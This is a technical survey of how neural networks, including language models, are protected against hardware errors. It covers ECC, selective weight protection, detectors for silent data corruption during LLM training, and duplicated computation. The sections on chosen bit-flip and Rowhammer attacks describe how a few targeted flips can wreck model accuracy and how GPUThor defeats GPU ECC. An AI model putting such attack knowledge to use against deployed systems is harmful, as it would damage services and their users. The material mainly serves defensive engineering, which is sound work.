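McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of Llama-style models with between 7.9 million and 930 million weights, using about 40,000 GPU-hours. The GPUs worked normally, and software simulated the faulty chip by removing groups of four products at rates from 0 to 20%. The simulated faults affected all the projections and the matrix products inside attention, but not the output head, normalisation or residual additions, so a real system would need reliable circuits for those operations.

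The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one on reliable hardware. If a model with N weights predicts text as well as an ordinary model with η weights, its useful capacity is η/N. For example, a model with one billion weights that only matches an ordinary model with 500 million has a useful capacity of 50%. For unlimited training data, the results fit the curve

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

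where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to a reference size, and the constants depend on the error rate. Useful capacity first falls as models grow, but beyond a certain size the last term dominates and capacity rises again. If the models protected themselves merely by keeping more copies of the same information, capacity should keep falling. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, but they did not look for such a code inside the models.

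Models had to be trained with faults to tolerate them. Without this training, they deteriorated quickly when errors occurred, and at high error rates more training data could make them worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the error rate exceeded the one used in training, but they needed more training data to reach the same quality.

It is a conjecture that capacity stays high in much larger models. The curve can't continue upwards indefinitely, because useful capacity would eventually exceed 100%. The analysis also assumes that errors don't change the best prediction quality a model of unlimited size could reach. If errors make that limit even slightly worse, an ordinary model of some fixed size will match any faulty model, however large, and η/N will fall towards zero as N grows. The largest models in the experiment were too small to show which of these outcomes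 is right. McCourt and colleagues estimate that testing models with about 100 billion weights would take around 100 million GPU-hours.

The simulation also assumed that the chip detects every error and that groups fail independently. A real chip could miss some errors or fail repeatedly in the same place. The experiment did not measure energy use. The method may eventually let chips run at very low voltage. At normal voltage, where errors are rare, recomputing the four products would be simpler and would not require a specially trained model.

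## How are a sensitive layer's stored weights protected, also against an attacker?

A flipped weight stays wrong until something corrects or reloads it, so repeating the layer's calculation gives the same wrong result. To protect stored weights, a system has to keep extra information about them. Error-correcting memory does this for all data, while newer methods do it only for the weights that matter most. These methods work well against random errors, but an attacker can target whatever they don't cover, and an attack published in August 2026 defeated error-correcting memory on at least one GPU.

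### How ECC corrects one flipped bit

ECC adds check bits to each word of memory. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in a certain group of positions. For example, a Hamming code, a common basis for memory ECC, puts the data bits 1, 0, 1, 1 at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. The table shows what happens when the bit at position 6 flips.

| Check bit | Positions in its group | Stored bits | After the flip |
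|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 (odd) |

Groups 2 and 4 now have odd counts, so the error is at position 2 + 4 = 6. Another check bit makes the count for the whole word even. A single flip makes this overall count odd, and the memory corrects the bit. Two flips leave it even while some group counts are odd, so the memory detects an error but can't locate it. Three flips make the overall count odd, as one flip does, so the memory may change a bit that was right.

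For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough to identify any bit position, and the overall check bit brings the total to eight. This adds 12.5% to the storage.

This is very effective against isolated errors. If each stored bit of Llama 2 7B's 16-bit weights had a one in a million chance of flipping, about 120,000 bits would flip, but about four words would contain more than one flip. If the chance were one in a thousand, about one word in 400 would contain more than one flip.

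Real flips also tend to come in clusters. In *Aspis* (2024), Schmedding, Yang and colleagues cite field data in which multi-bit faults were as common as single-bit faults in DDR4, a widespread type of main memory. When ECC detects a double error, the program stops, which can be dangerous in a moving car. Stronger codes such as Chipkill can correct several bits, but Schmedding and colleagues consider them too costly.

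### Extra copies of the important weights

Aspis is a PyTorch library that stores redundant data for selected weights only, so that it can correct errors in them instead of stopping. Fault injection is too slow for choosing these weights. VGG19, an image classifier, has more than 20 million 32-bit weights in its convolutional layers, so testing every bit flip would take more than 640 million experiments.

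Schmedding and colleagues instead use the Taylor criterion, which comes from research on shrinking networks. It estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed, which is roughly

gradient of the loss × weight.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights. Storing three copies of the top 5% of weights would then add 10% to the memory for weights.

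The estimate is weaker for floating-point weights because it measures the effect of removing a weight, whereas a flipped exponent bit can make a weight enormous, even if it was close to zero and unimportant. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In most of them, between 40% and 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The share was about half because ReLU removes the large negative values that a huge negative weight usually produces. In a network whose activation function let negative values through, the share was 99%.

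If nearly half the weights are dangerous, storing extra copies of a few per cent of the weights leaves most of the dangerous ones unprotected. Protecting the most dangerous bit of every weight would reduce the danger more. In a layer where all weights are between −2 and 2, the top exponent bit is always 0, so software can repair it by setting it to 0, without a stored copy.

### SANAI: hiding parity in tolerant layers

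Check bits need not take up extra memory if they can replace weight bits that hardly affect the output. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, a method published in November, apply this idea to networks with 8-bit integer weights. In such a weight, each bit matters twice as much as the one below it. The method has five steps:

1. Flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure the loss of accuracy.
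2. Select layers, most sensitive first, until they hold a set share of the weights. This share was mostly about 20% for networks that classify small images and 40% for larger image networks and language models.
3. Protect only the top three to five bits of each selected weight. With four bits each, 12 weights give a group of 48 bits. An error-correcting code adds 88 parity bits and can correct any 12 wrong bits in the group.
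4. Write the parity into the low-order bits of the most tolerant layers, in a pattern that depends on a secret key.
5. When the weights are read, use the key to recover the parity and correct the protected bits.

For language models, the researchers skipped the injections in step 1. In tests with random errors, they ranked layers by the size of their weights, and in tests with attacks, they ranked them by gradient × weight.

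When 6% of the bits flip, about one group in 300,000 has more errors than the code can correct, rising to about 15% of groups when 20% flip. The table shows accuracy with SANAI.

| Network and images | No errors | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 94.54% | 93.06% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.83% | 82.41% | 80.88% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.59% | 85.28% | 77.89% |
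| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.86% | 61.96% | 53.22% |

Without protection, the ImageNet networks fell below 1% accuracy at the 12% rate. Still, the summary claim that SANAI stays within about one point of normal accuracy overstates the results, especially for the last two networks. The claim also doesn't hold for language models. With 6% of bits flipped, Qwen2.5-7B kept its normal perplexity, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues explain that part of the parity in those runs was stored inside the protected layers, where errors corrupted it too.

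The main limit of these results is that the standard tests put errors only in the protected layers, not in the layers holding the parity. When errors struck every layer of ResNet-18 at the 12% rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3% instead of 93.06%, still far above the 10.8% without protection.

The hidden parity also needs a lot of room. Protecting three bits of a weight takes 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 parity bits, and the method hides up to five in each tolerant weight. The parity therefore fits only if the protected share ρ satisfies

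5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ), or ρ ≤ 48%.

Protecting four bits lowers the ceiling to about 41%, which the larger networks nearly reach. Hiding five bits in a tolerant weight leaves only three of its eight bits for its own value. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that hiding parity changes a weight by at most one step.

Earlier methods also hid parity in weights but treated all layers alike. With 6% of bits flipped in bursts, the best of them kept 94% of its normal accuracy on average, compared with 97% for SANAI. The baseline networks differed, so the three-point gain is only approximate.

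A circuit that checks weights as the chip loads them added 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and did not slow it down. The circuit uses a weaker code that only detects errors, and software corrects them, so the 0.41% does not measure the overhead of the correction in the table.

### When an attacker chooses the bits

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes bits of a model in memory. Rowhammer lets a program on the same machine do this without permission to write to the model's memory. The attacker may want to make the model useless, or to cause a particular wrong answer while everything else looks normal.

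Bit flips chosen by an attacker do far more damage than random ones. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than five chosen flips ruined the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-34, while more than 100 random flips had little effect.

If a protection corrects 99% of harmful random errors, harm becomes 100 times rarer, but an attacker who knows the protection picks from the other 1%. Coverage against an attacker therefore depends on whether any harmful bits remain within reach and how many of them the attacker has to flip.

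A published sensitivity ranking helps defenders choose what to protect, although it also helps attackers choose targets. In the image networks that Rahaman and colleagues attacked, 76% to 100% of the chosen flips hit weights that SANAI already protected. In language models, the ranking used for random errors never selected the small attention projections that the attacks targeted, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. Ranking by gradient × weight selected those projections even when the protected share was only 10%.

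How a code groups the weights also affects how well it protects them. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in a ResNet-18 protected by a lighter version of their code, which corrects up to four errors per group. When each group held neighbouring weights, 22 groups received more than four errors, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.1%. When a secret key scattered the weights among the groups, the same flips put at most three errors in any group, and accuracy was 94.9%.

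On ImageNet, the scattered code protected 10% of ResNet-18's weights and corrected every group, but bit flips in the other 90% reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

The results for language models are better. An attack with 160 bit flips lowered the MMLU score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%. In a smaller model, an attacker who knew how the code grouped the weights needed about 23 times as many flips to do the same damage as on the unprotected model.

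### Bounded activations as a defence

Limiting activations, as Ranger does for random errors, also makes an attack harder. Hong and colleagues capped activations either at 6 or at the highest value recorded in each layer, without retraining the networks. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than a tenth.

| Network | Upper bound | Accuracy without flips | Vulnerable weights |
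|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | highest recorded | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16 | none | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| VGG16 | highest recorded | 64.28% | 12.14% |

The recorded bounds did not reduce accuracy, and they protected most of the vulnerable weights. If every vulnerable weight were equally likely to be hit, the bounds would make harm from random errors about nine times rarer in AlexNet. But 5.32% of AlexNet's 61 million weights, more than three million, remain vulnerable, and the last layer stays exposed, as it does with Ranger. An attacker who can reach any bit needs only one vulnerable weight, so the bounds provide very little protection against such an attacker.

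A bit flip can change an integer weight by only a limited amount, so switching a small digit-recognition network to 8-bit integer weights reduced the share of weights vulnerable to a single flip from 49% to zero. The switch does not protect against several flips. In DNN-Defender's tests, 20 chosen flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 from 91.71% to 10.90%, about what guessing would achieve.

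### Defences inside the memory chip

A Rowhammer attack must access a row thousands of times before the memory next refreshes the neighbouring rows. Two proposed designs interrupt this process around the rows that hold sensitive weights.

DNN-Defender moves the weights before an attacker can make enough memory accesses to flip their bits. The memory swaps the sensitive row with one at a random location. The swap restores the row's electric charge, so an attacker who finds the new location has to start again. To choose which rows to protect, Zhou and colleagues run a known attack on their own copy of the model, note which bits it selects, then repeat the attack with those bits excluded.

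*DRAM-Locker*, by largely the same team (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), blocks access to the rows next to the weights. Locking the weights themselves would be impractical because the model reads them constantly. If a legitimate program needs data from a locked row, the memory first swaps that data into an unlocked row.

| | DNN-Defender | DRAM-Locker |
|---|---|---|
| Added chip area | 0.02% | 0.02% |
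| Added storage | none | 56 KB of fast memory for the list of locked rows |
| Estimated time to break | about 1,180 days, if a flip takes 4,000 accesses | over 500 days, if a flip takes 1,000 accesses and 10% of copies fail |

Both papers report that ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy of 91.71% when an attacker tried to flip 1,150 bits. This follows almost directly from the setup, since the defence protected the same number of vulnerable bits. In a more informative test, the attacker went on to flip unprotected bits. When 8,000 bits of VGG-11 were protected instead of 2,000, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips. With 24,000 protected bits, further chosen flips did no more damage than random ones.

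All these results come from simulations. Both designs need memory controllers that can copy rows inside the chip, and both assume that an attack disturbs only the two adjacent rows, although the DRAM-Locker paper cites an attack that works from a greater distance. Neither design corrects a bit that has already flipped, so they don't help against particle strikes or failing memory.

### Defences for compiled models

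Some systems compile a model into a standalone program that contains both its weights and its instructions. A flipped bit in an instruction can do more damage than one in a weight. In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested every instruction bit in 13 such programs. On average, 2.88% of the bits reduced the model to guessing when flipped alone. Storing the weights in eight bits did not prevent this. An attacker can also flip bits in the instructions of a check meant to protect the weights.

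BitShield combines two checks:

- **The model's behaviour.** For each input, the program calculates how the last layer's weights would have to change to turn its answer into a random guess. It raises an alarm if the total size of these changes is outside the range seen on the training data, plus a margin.
- **The instructions.** Before each layer, the program compares a checksum of its instructions with a stored value. It also uses the checksum to decode numbers that the behaviour check needs. If an attacker changes the instructions, the decoded numbers are wrong and the behaviour check is likely to raise an alarm.

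Chen and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the full design, and counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected. The average success rate fell from 98.75% to 2.49%. No attack on the instructions succeeded, but 7.48% of attacks on the weights did, and about 15% did when the attacker tried hardest to avoid detection.

The checks added 2.47% to the running time on average and 8.22% for ImageNet, which has many more labels. No ordinary test images triggered false alarms, but up to 1.32% of images from unrelated datasets did.

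BitShield can only stop the program, so an attacker who wants to interrupt the service still succeeds. It also needs gradients, so it doesn't work for models with integer weights (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025, *ObfusBFA*).

ObfusBFA instead shifts the model's weights and instructions to unpredictable positions, so a bit flip aimed at one of them hits something else. It does this by inserting layers that return their input unchanged, neurons whose weights are all zero, and instructions that do nothing, none of which change the model's answers. The system can create a new layout about every ten minutes.

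Ten chosen bit flips lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 75.84% to 0.10%, but with ObfusBFA it was 75.85% after the attack. ObfusBFA also reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at particular wrong answers from 77–100% to 0–21%. Moving the weights increased ResNet20's running time by 6.6%. Moving the instructions changed running time by between −13% and +5%, with the decreases occurring because some programs happened to run faster in the new layout.

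The method depends on the attacker not seeing the layout. It also assumes that random flips are nearly harmless, which is questionable for 32-bit weights. Hong and colleagues simulated attackers who knew nothing about a VGG16 model and couldn't choose which bits flipped. On average, 15.6 of 25 attempts were still effective.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

These attacks now work on GPU memory as well as main memory. In July 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU. Researchers at the University of Toronto used it to lower the accuracy of an AI model on an A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory.

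Nvidia advised switching on system-level ECC, which was off in that test. The advice covers cards including workstation and data-centre models from the Volta to the Blackwell generation, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The newer Hopper and Blackwell cards also have ECC inside the memory chips, switched on by default, according to Hellstrom (2025) in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*. System-level ECC reduces the card's available memory and speed, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*.

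In August 2026 researchers published GPUThor, an attack that defeats system-level ECC by flipping several bits at once. ECC had stopped GPUHammer and a later attack, GPUBreach, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a network for shared scientific computing. GPUThor can also give an attacker full control of the computer that contains the GPU (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). By then Nvidia had been recommending ECC for a year (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026). The company has since updated its guidance.

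GPUThor targets workstation cards with GDDR6 and does not show that the attack works on data-centre GPUs with other types of memory. ECC is still worth using on the affected cards because it corrects random errors and stops the older attacks. But ECC alone no longer makes it safe to let strangers run programs on a GPU that holds an important model. Giving the model its own GPU keeps those programs away from its memory.

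An attacker with full control of the computer can also defeat most of the software defences by overwriting the weights directly, reading SANAI's key or looking up ObfusBFA's current layout.

### Protections that work against both

| Protection | Random errors in weights | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated calculation | no help if both copies read the same weight | no help |
| ECC | corrects one flip per word | harder to attack, but GPUThor defeats it |
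| Three copies of a weight | corrects errors in one copy | attacker has to change the same bit in two copies |
| SANAI | corrects many flips in protected layers | strong while the key is secret; other layers stay exposed |
| Activation bounds | prevent most harm | leave millions of usable weights |
| 8-bit weights | limit the damage | stop single flips, but not 20 |
| DNN-Defender, DRAM-Locker | no help | block Rowhammer in simulation |
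| ObfusBFA | no help | strong while the layout is secret |

Methods that restore the exact weights lose the least effectiveness when errors come from an attacker rather than chance, and methods that only make harm less likely lose the most. A program can restore any layer exactly by regularly verifying its checksum and reloading the weights from a clean copy if the check fails. An ordinary sum is too weak against an attacker, who can raise one weight by 64 and lower another by 64 without changing the sum. A cryptographic hash, a short code that is practically impossible to preserve while changing the data, detects such attacks and random errors equally well. It works whichever bits the attacker changes, and however many, as long as the attacker can't reach the clean copy or the checking program. After an error, the model still runs with wrong weights until the next check. Moving data off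 failing memory pages, as Copy-on-Flip does, could shorten that time in main memory but not on a GPU.

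## Does protecting selected operations work during training?

Protecting selected operations can keep a training run close to normal while slowing it by only a few percent, at least in experiments that inject random bit flips. But ranking the layers of a finished model by fault sensitivity is a poor way to choose what to protect during training, because errors in the backward pass do lasting harm almost wherever they occur. Duplicating the whole computation now slows training by only 3% to 14%, so selective protection has an advantage mainly on very large clusters.

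### What training adds

A training step has four stages:

1. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software calculates the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and calculates the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. The GPUs, each of which has processed different text, average their gradients.
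4. The optimiser, usually a method called AdamW, uses the average to change the weights.

A transient arithmetic error during training can enter the weights and stay there, whereas in a finished model, which runs only the forward pass, it affects one answer. The AdamW optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so one bad gradient influences several later updates. Averaging gradients across GPUs spreads the error to all of them. If one of 1,000 GPUs produces a gradient of one million where the others produce 1, every GPU receives an average of about 1,000.

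### How often large runs find silent corruption

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours during that run. Altenbernd and colleagues report that six of the incidents were silent data corruption, and Tung and colleagues put its share of unexpected interruptions at 1.4%. Google estimated that silent data corruption would disrupt training of its Gemini models once every one to two weeks.

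ByteDance's figures are more informative because it searched for errors during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its detection system, AEGIS, which found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. On 10,000 GPUs, that would be one incident about every eight days, compared with one every 15 days at Meta's rate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss, so a company that investigates only visible failures probably misses most cases.

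### Why one random bit flip is a poor model

Every incident that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. An experiment that flips one bit per run imitates a particle striking a healthy chip, so it does not reproduce these recurring faults.

In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters by replaying the training work that had exposed them. Some gave a wrong result every time, others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The errors also depended on the data, and one GPU failed only when the inputs were within certain ranges. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication calculated correctly in bfloat16 and float16, but each failed in at least one other format. About 40% of the defects appeared around a year after installation, and error rates usually rose from then on.

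A defect can also corrupt many values at once. Lei and colleagues traced one such defect to a single matrix unit that produced groups of four neighbouring wrong values at regular intervals.

These defects are in circuits rather than in particular layers. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first wrong result came from a general matrix multiplication on four GPUs, a mixture-of-experts operation on four and attention on three. On the remaining GPUs, it came from operations such as normalisation, averaging or moving data to new positions. One error corrupted the count of tokens assigned to each expert, and the program later crashed in correct code. This variety is another reason to doubt layer rankings based on random bit flips.

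### Lasting damage from the backward pass

Altenbernd and colleagues simulated a recurring fault while training Llama-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU. A tool flipped a bit in the input of selected matrix-multiply instructions and restored it afterwards, so only those calculations used the wrong value.

Some errors in the forward pass raised the loss briefly, and some pushed attention scores as high as about 10^20, but the final loss hardly changed. Errors in the backward pass raised the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradients) from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and some made it infinite. Several of these backward-pass errors also left the model with a higher final loss.

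Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, prevented the worst outcomes. Without it, one huge gradient made AdamW's running average of squared gradients infinite. AdamW divides by the square root of that average, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled. Clipping multiplies every gradient by τ/G when the gradient norm G exceeds a limit τ. If G is infinite, this factor is zero, so the step's data contributes nothing to training. On a large cluster, one faulty GPU could waste the work of all the others for that step.

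The harm depended strongly on how often the fault recurred. The table shows the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps, with faults in one backward operation.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* reports that, in experiments on real faulty machines, the damage from corruption correlated strongly with how stable the training was.

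### Picking out harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector ignores individual layers and monitors the size of the weight changes. Let R be the root-mean-square change in whichever group of weights changes most. The detector flags a step if

ΔR > μ ÷ (α × √ΔG),

where ΔR is the difference in R from the previous step, μ is the average of ΔR during the early part of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With their choice of α = 0.05, a rise of 4 in the norm means that ΔR must exceed ten times its average. After a rise of 10,000, a fifth of the average is enough. An infinite or NaN norm always triggers an alarm. The software then repeats the step.

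In the main test, faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. Without the detector, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps, and the largest model's loss after 10,000 steps was 3.34, compared with 3.26 when there were no faults. With the detector, the loss was 3.26 and training took about 1% longer.

The test favoured the detector because the researchers injected faults only into the two backward operations where faults did the most harm, and stopped injecting them while the step was repeated. The detector will also usually miss an error that shrinks gradients, because in its formula ΔG is zero and the limit is infinite when the gradient norm doesn't rise.

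Other monitors of this kind missed most faults in fault-injection tests by Zheng and colleagues. Monitoring the loss detected 16% of faults, and monitoring the gradient norm detected 17%. An older method that checks the optimiser's running averages against calculated bounds detected 33%.

### Correcting extreme values in attention

In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) protected only attention, and only against infinite, NaN and near-infinite values. They fine-tuned four small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and put one such value into one of attention's matrix products. A run counted as failed if its loss became NaN. Infinities and NaNs caused failure in more than half of cases, wherever they occurred. Near-infinite values caused it in 10.3% to 54.0% of cases when they were in the queries, but in only 1.0% to 6.3% when in the value vectors.

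An ordinary checksum can detect an infinity but can't locate it, because the division used to find its position becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. ATTNChecker therefore searches the affected row or column for the extreme value and reconstructs the correct value from the checksum and the remaining entries. It also carries checksums from one multiplication to the next, so it needs to check only three results for six multiplications.

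The method corrected every injected error and made training steps 7% longer on average. Correcting an error added less than 10% to the step's duration, while reloading a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and repeating the step added more than 200%, even assuming the system saves a checkpoint at every step. However, the 100% correction rate applies only to extreme values in the forward pass of attention, and errors elsewhere turned out to matter more.

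### TrainSDC

*TrainSDC* compares errors in all the main parts of a transformer block, in both the forward and backward passes. In two models with about 130 million weights, the researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time during 1% of training steps. Errors in the value vectors and the MLP raised the loss sharply, but later training repaired most of the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, but left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Softmax hides the size of such an error, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

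This is nearly the opposite of the FT2 rule for trained models, which leaves queries and keys unprotected. In the backward pass, most locations were about equally sensitive.

The protection has three parts:

1. Each GPU calculates the queries and keys twice, including their normalisation and position encoding, and compares short fingerprints of the results.
2. A guard measures how much the vectors grow at the residual additions in four of the blocks. It compares each GPU with the median of the others, which have the same weights and should show similar growth.
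3. The software multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update.

If either of the first two parts raises an alarm, the system discards the gradients and repeats the step before it changes any weights.

The third part, scaling, makes many bit flips harmless. A gradient of 2^(−20) has the bfloat16 exponent field 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 01111010, and flipping the same bit divides the gradient by 65,536. Scaling does not protect against a chip that produces zeros.

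The two forward checks detected 71.22% of injected forward errors in Llama 3.2 1B and 62.86% in Qwen3-0.6B. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps. Detection depended on how many values each error corrupted:

| Wrong values | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.42% | 40.94% |
| 1,000 | 83.87% | 69.23% |
| 100,000 | 86.35% | 78.41% |

The guard misses small corruptions because it averages over so many numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a sequence of 1,024 tokens has about two million numbers at each residual addition. If all are around 1 and ten of them become 10, the root mean square rises by only 0.02%. One of the guard's alarm limits is 0.7% to 3.3% in the later blocks it monitors. If 100,000 of the numbers become 10, the root mean square more than doubles.

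The second calculation caught every error in the queries and keys. The attention scores and weights come after the part that the GPU repeats. Errors there made up 29% of the misses, and larger ones were no easier to detect.

The researchers also tested each part alone and compared the method with earlier ones. The table shows how much the errors raised Llama's perplexity by the end of training.

| Protection | 10 wrong values | 100,000 wrong values |
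|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | training failed |
| ATTNChecker | 4.07 | 25.40 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Queries and keys calculated twice | 4.00 | 21.70 |
| Residual guard | 3.37 | 21.40 |
| Gradient scaling | 0.07 | overflow |
| All three parts of TrainSDC | about 0 | 0.17 |

For small corruptions, gradient scaling alone prevented 98% of the harm, although it doesn't target specific layers. Forward errors therefore caused very little of the lasting damage, so failing to detect more than half of them mattered less than it might seem. Protecting only the queries and keys prevented almost no harm. All three parts were needed to protect against large corruptions.

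The complete method lengthened training steps by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. These results are for transient errors, which the researchers switched off during the repeated step. A defective GPU could make the same mistake in both calculations of the queries and keys, or make it again when it repeats the step.

### Duplicating everything

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs every operation twice and avoids most of the overhead by using two features of large training runs.

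To save memory, many training runs discard the activations from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. SpareTrain compares the two sets, so checking much of the forward pass takes little extra arithmetic. GPUs also spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, and SpareTrain uses these gaps to repeat other operations. It has to keep the inputs and outputs of those operations in memory until it repeats them. If memory runs short, it repeats the shortest operations immediately.

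The method slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. Park and colleagues give these speeds for Llama 3 70B at the largest batch size they tried, in tokens per second:

| Memory per GPU | No protection | Plain duplication | SpareTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 262 | 192 | 252 |
| 94 GB | 376 | 247 | 324 |
| 141 GB | 445 | 296 | 398 |

Even plain duplication reduces speed by only 27% to 34% here, because the GPUs are not calculating all the time. SpareTrain slows training least with 80 GB of memory, probably because less memory forces the model to be split over more GPUs, which then wait for each other more.

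### What remains of the case for selection

For a run on a few dozen GPUs, full duplication is a strong choice. It covers errors of any size in the forward and backward passes, in nonlinear operations as well as matrix products, and it doesn't require ranking layers first. TrainSDC has lower overhead but misses many forward errors and relies partly on errors being bit flips.

SpareTrain's low overhead depends on idle time and spare memory. Fine-tuning on a single GPU involves no waiting for other GPUs, and overlapping communication with calculation leaves less idle time. SpareTrain can also miss permanent faults, as can any method that repeats a calculation on the same hardware.

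The case for protecting only selected operations is stronger on very large clusters. Slowing 10,000 GPUs by 3% to 14% wastes the equivalent of 300 to 1,400 of them. AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%, equivalent to losing 86 of 10,000 GPUs. It also recalculates activations and compares them with the originals, which exposed 12 of the 18 incidents. It uses checksums for matrix products and attention, but only on a random sample of operations.

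AEGIS's attention check uses the fact that each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the gradients of the value vectors have the same sum as the gradients of the outputs. Suppose two tokens have weights of (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5), and the gradients of their outputs are 4 and 8. The gradients of the two value vectors are then 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, and both pairs of gradients add up to 12. If an error changes a weight so that a token's weights no longer add up to 1, the two sums usually differ. AEGIS repeats suspicious checksum-protected calculations in idle time and reports an error only if the results differ.

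Checking only a sample of operations works well for defective chips because their errors recur and the system needs to catch only one. If it checks 10% of the affected operations, it has a 10% chance of catching a single transient error, but a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 recurring errors. Engineers can then remove the GPU and restart training from an earlier checkpoint. They should choose checks more to cover different kinds of defects than to protect the most sensitive layers. No single AEGIS check identified all eight machines with known defects, but together the checks did. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified two of the eight.

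Finding a GPU that always makes the same mistake requires comparing its results with those of other hardware. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to do this. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. If both halves are healthy, the fingerprints match exactly, provided that the software fixes the order of every addition. Fixing the order changed step times by less than 0.01%. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs, and interrupted jobs could resume within an hour. However, SDCHunter runs only after a warning sign, and most of the incidents that AEGIS found gave no such sign.

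## How should the options be compared and combined?

Published percentages rarely show which protection is better, because studies count different errors, harms and overheads. Engineers can compare the options by calculating, for their own layer, how many failures per billion hours remain with each option and how many milliseconds it takes. The best result often comes from combining a low-overhead protection against most of the harmful errors with a second one for the errors that the first misses.

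### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Studies calculate coverage as a share of different totals. *TrainSDC* reports 71.22% coverage for Llama as a share of all injected forward errors, including harmless ones. The 82.20% coverage for computing a language model's first token twice is a share of only the errors that lowered accuracy.

Harm rates also depend on which bits researchers flip. When Geissler and colleagues flipped any of the 32 bits in a ResNet-50 weight, 1.8% of the flips changed the label. In the same networks, the rates were about four times as high when they flipped only sign and exponent bits. Researchers also define harm differently, from any changed token to a steering angle wrong by more than 120 degrees.

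Overhead can mean arithmetic, time, energy or chip area. Ranger adds 0.53% to the arithmetic but 2.4% to the running time. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot-like agents on low-voltage chips, reports the same saving as 40.6% of the energy for computation, 29.5% to 37.3% of the chip's energy, and about 15% to 30% more battery life.

### The main options

| Option | What it detects | Does it correct? | Main gaps | Main cost | Access needed |
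|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | differences between two results | after a retry | permanent faults on shared hardware, shared wrong weights | time, or a second circuit | the layer's code |
| Triplication | differences between three results | yes, by majority | same as duplication | two extra calculations or circuits | the layer's code or the chip design |
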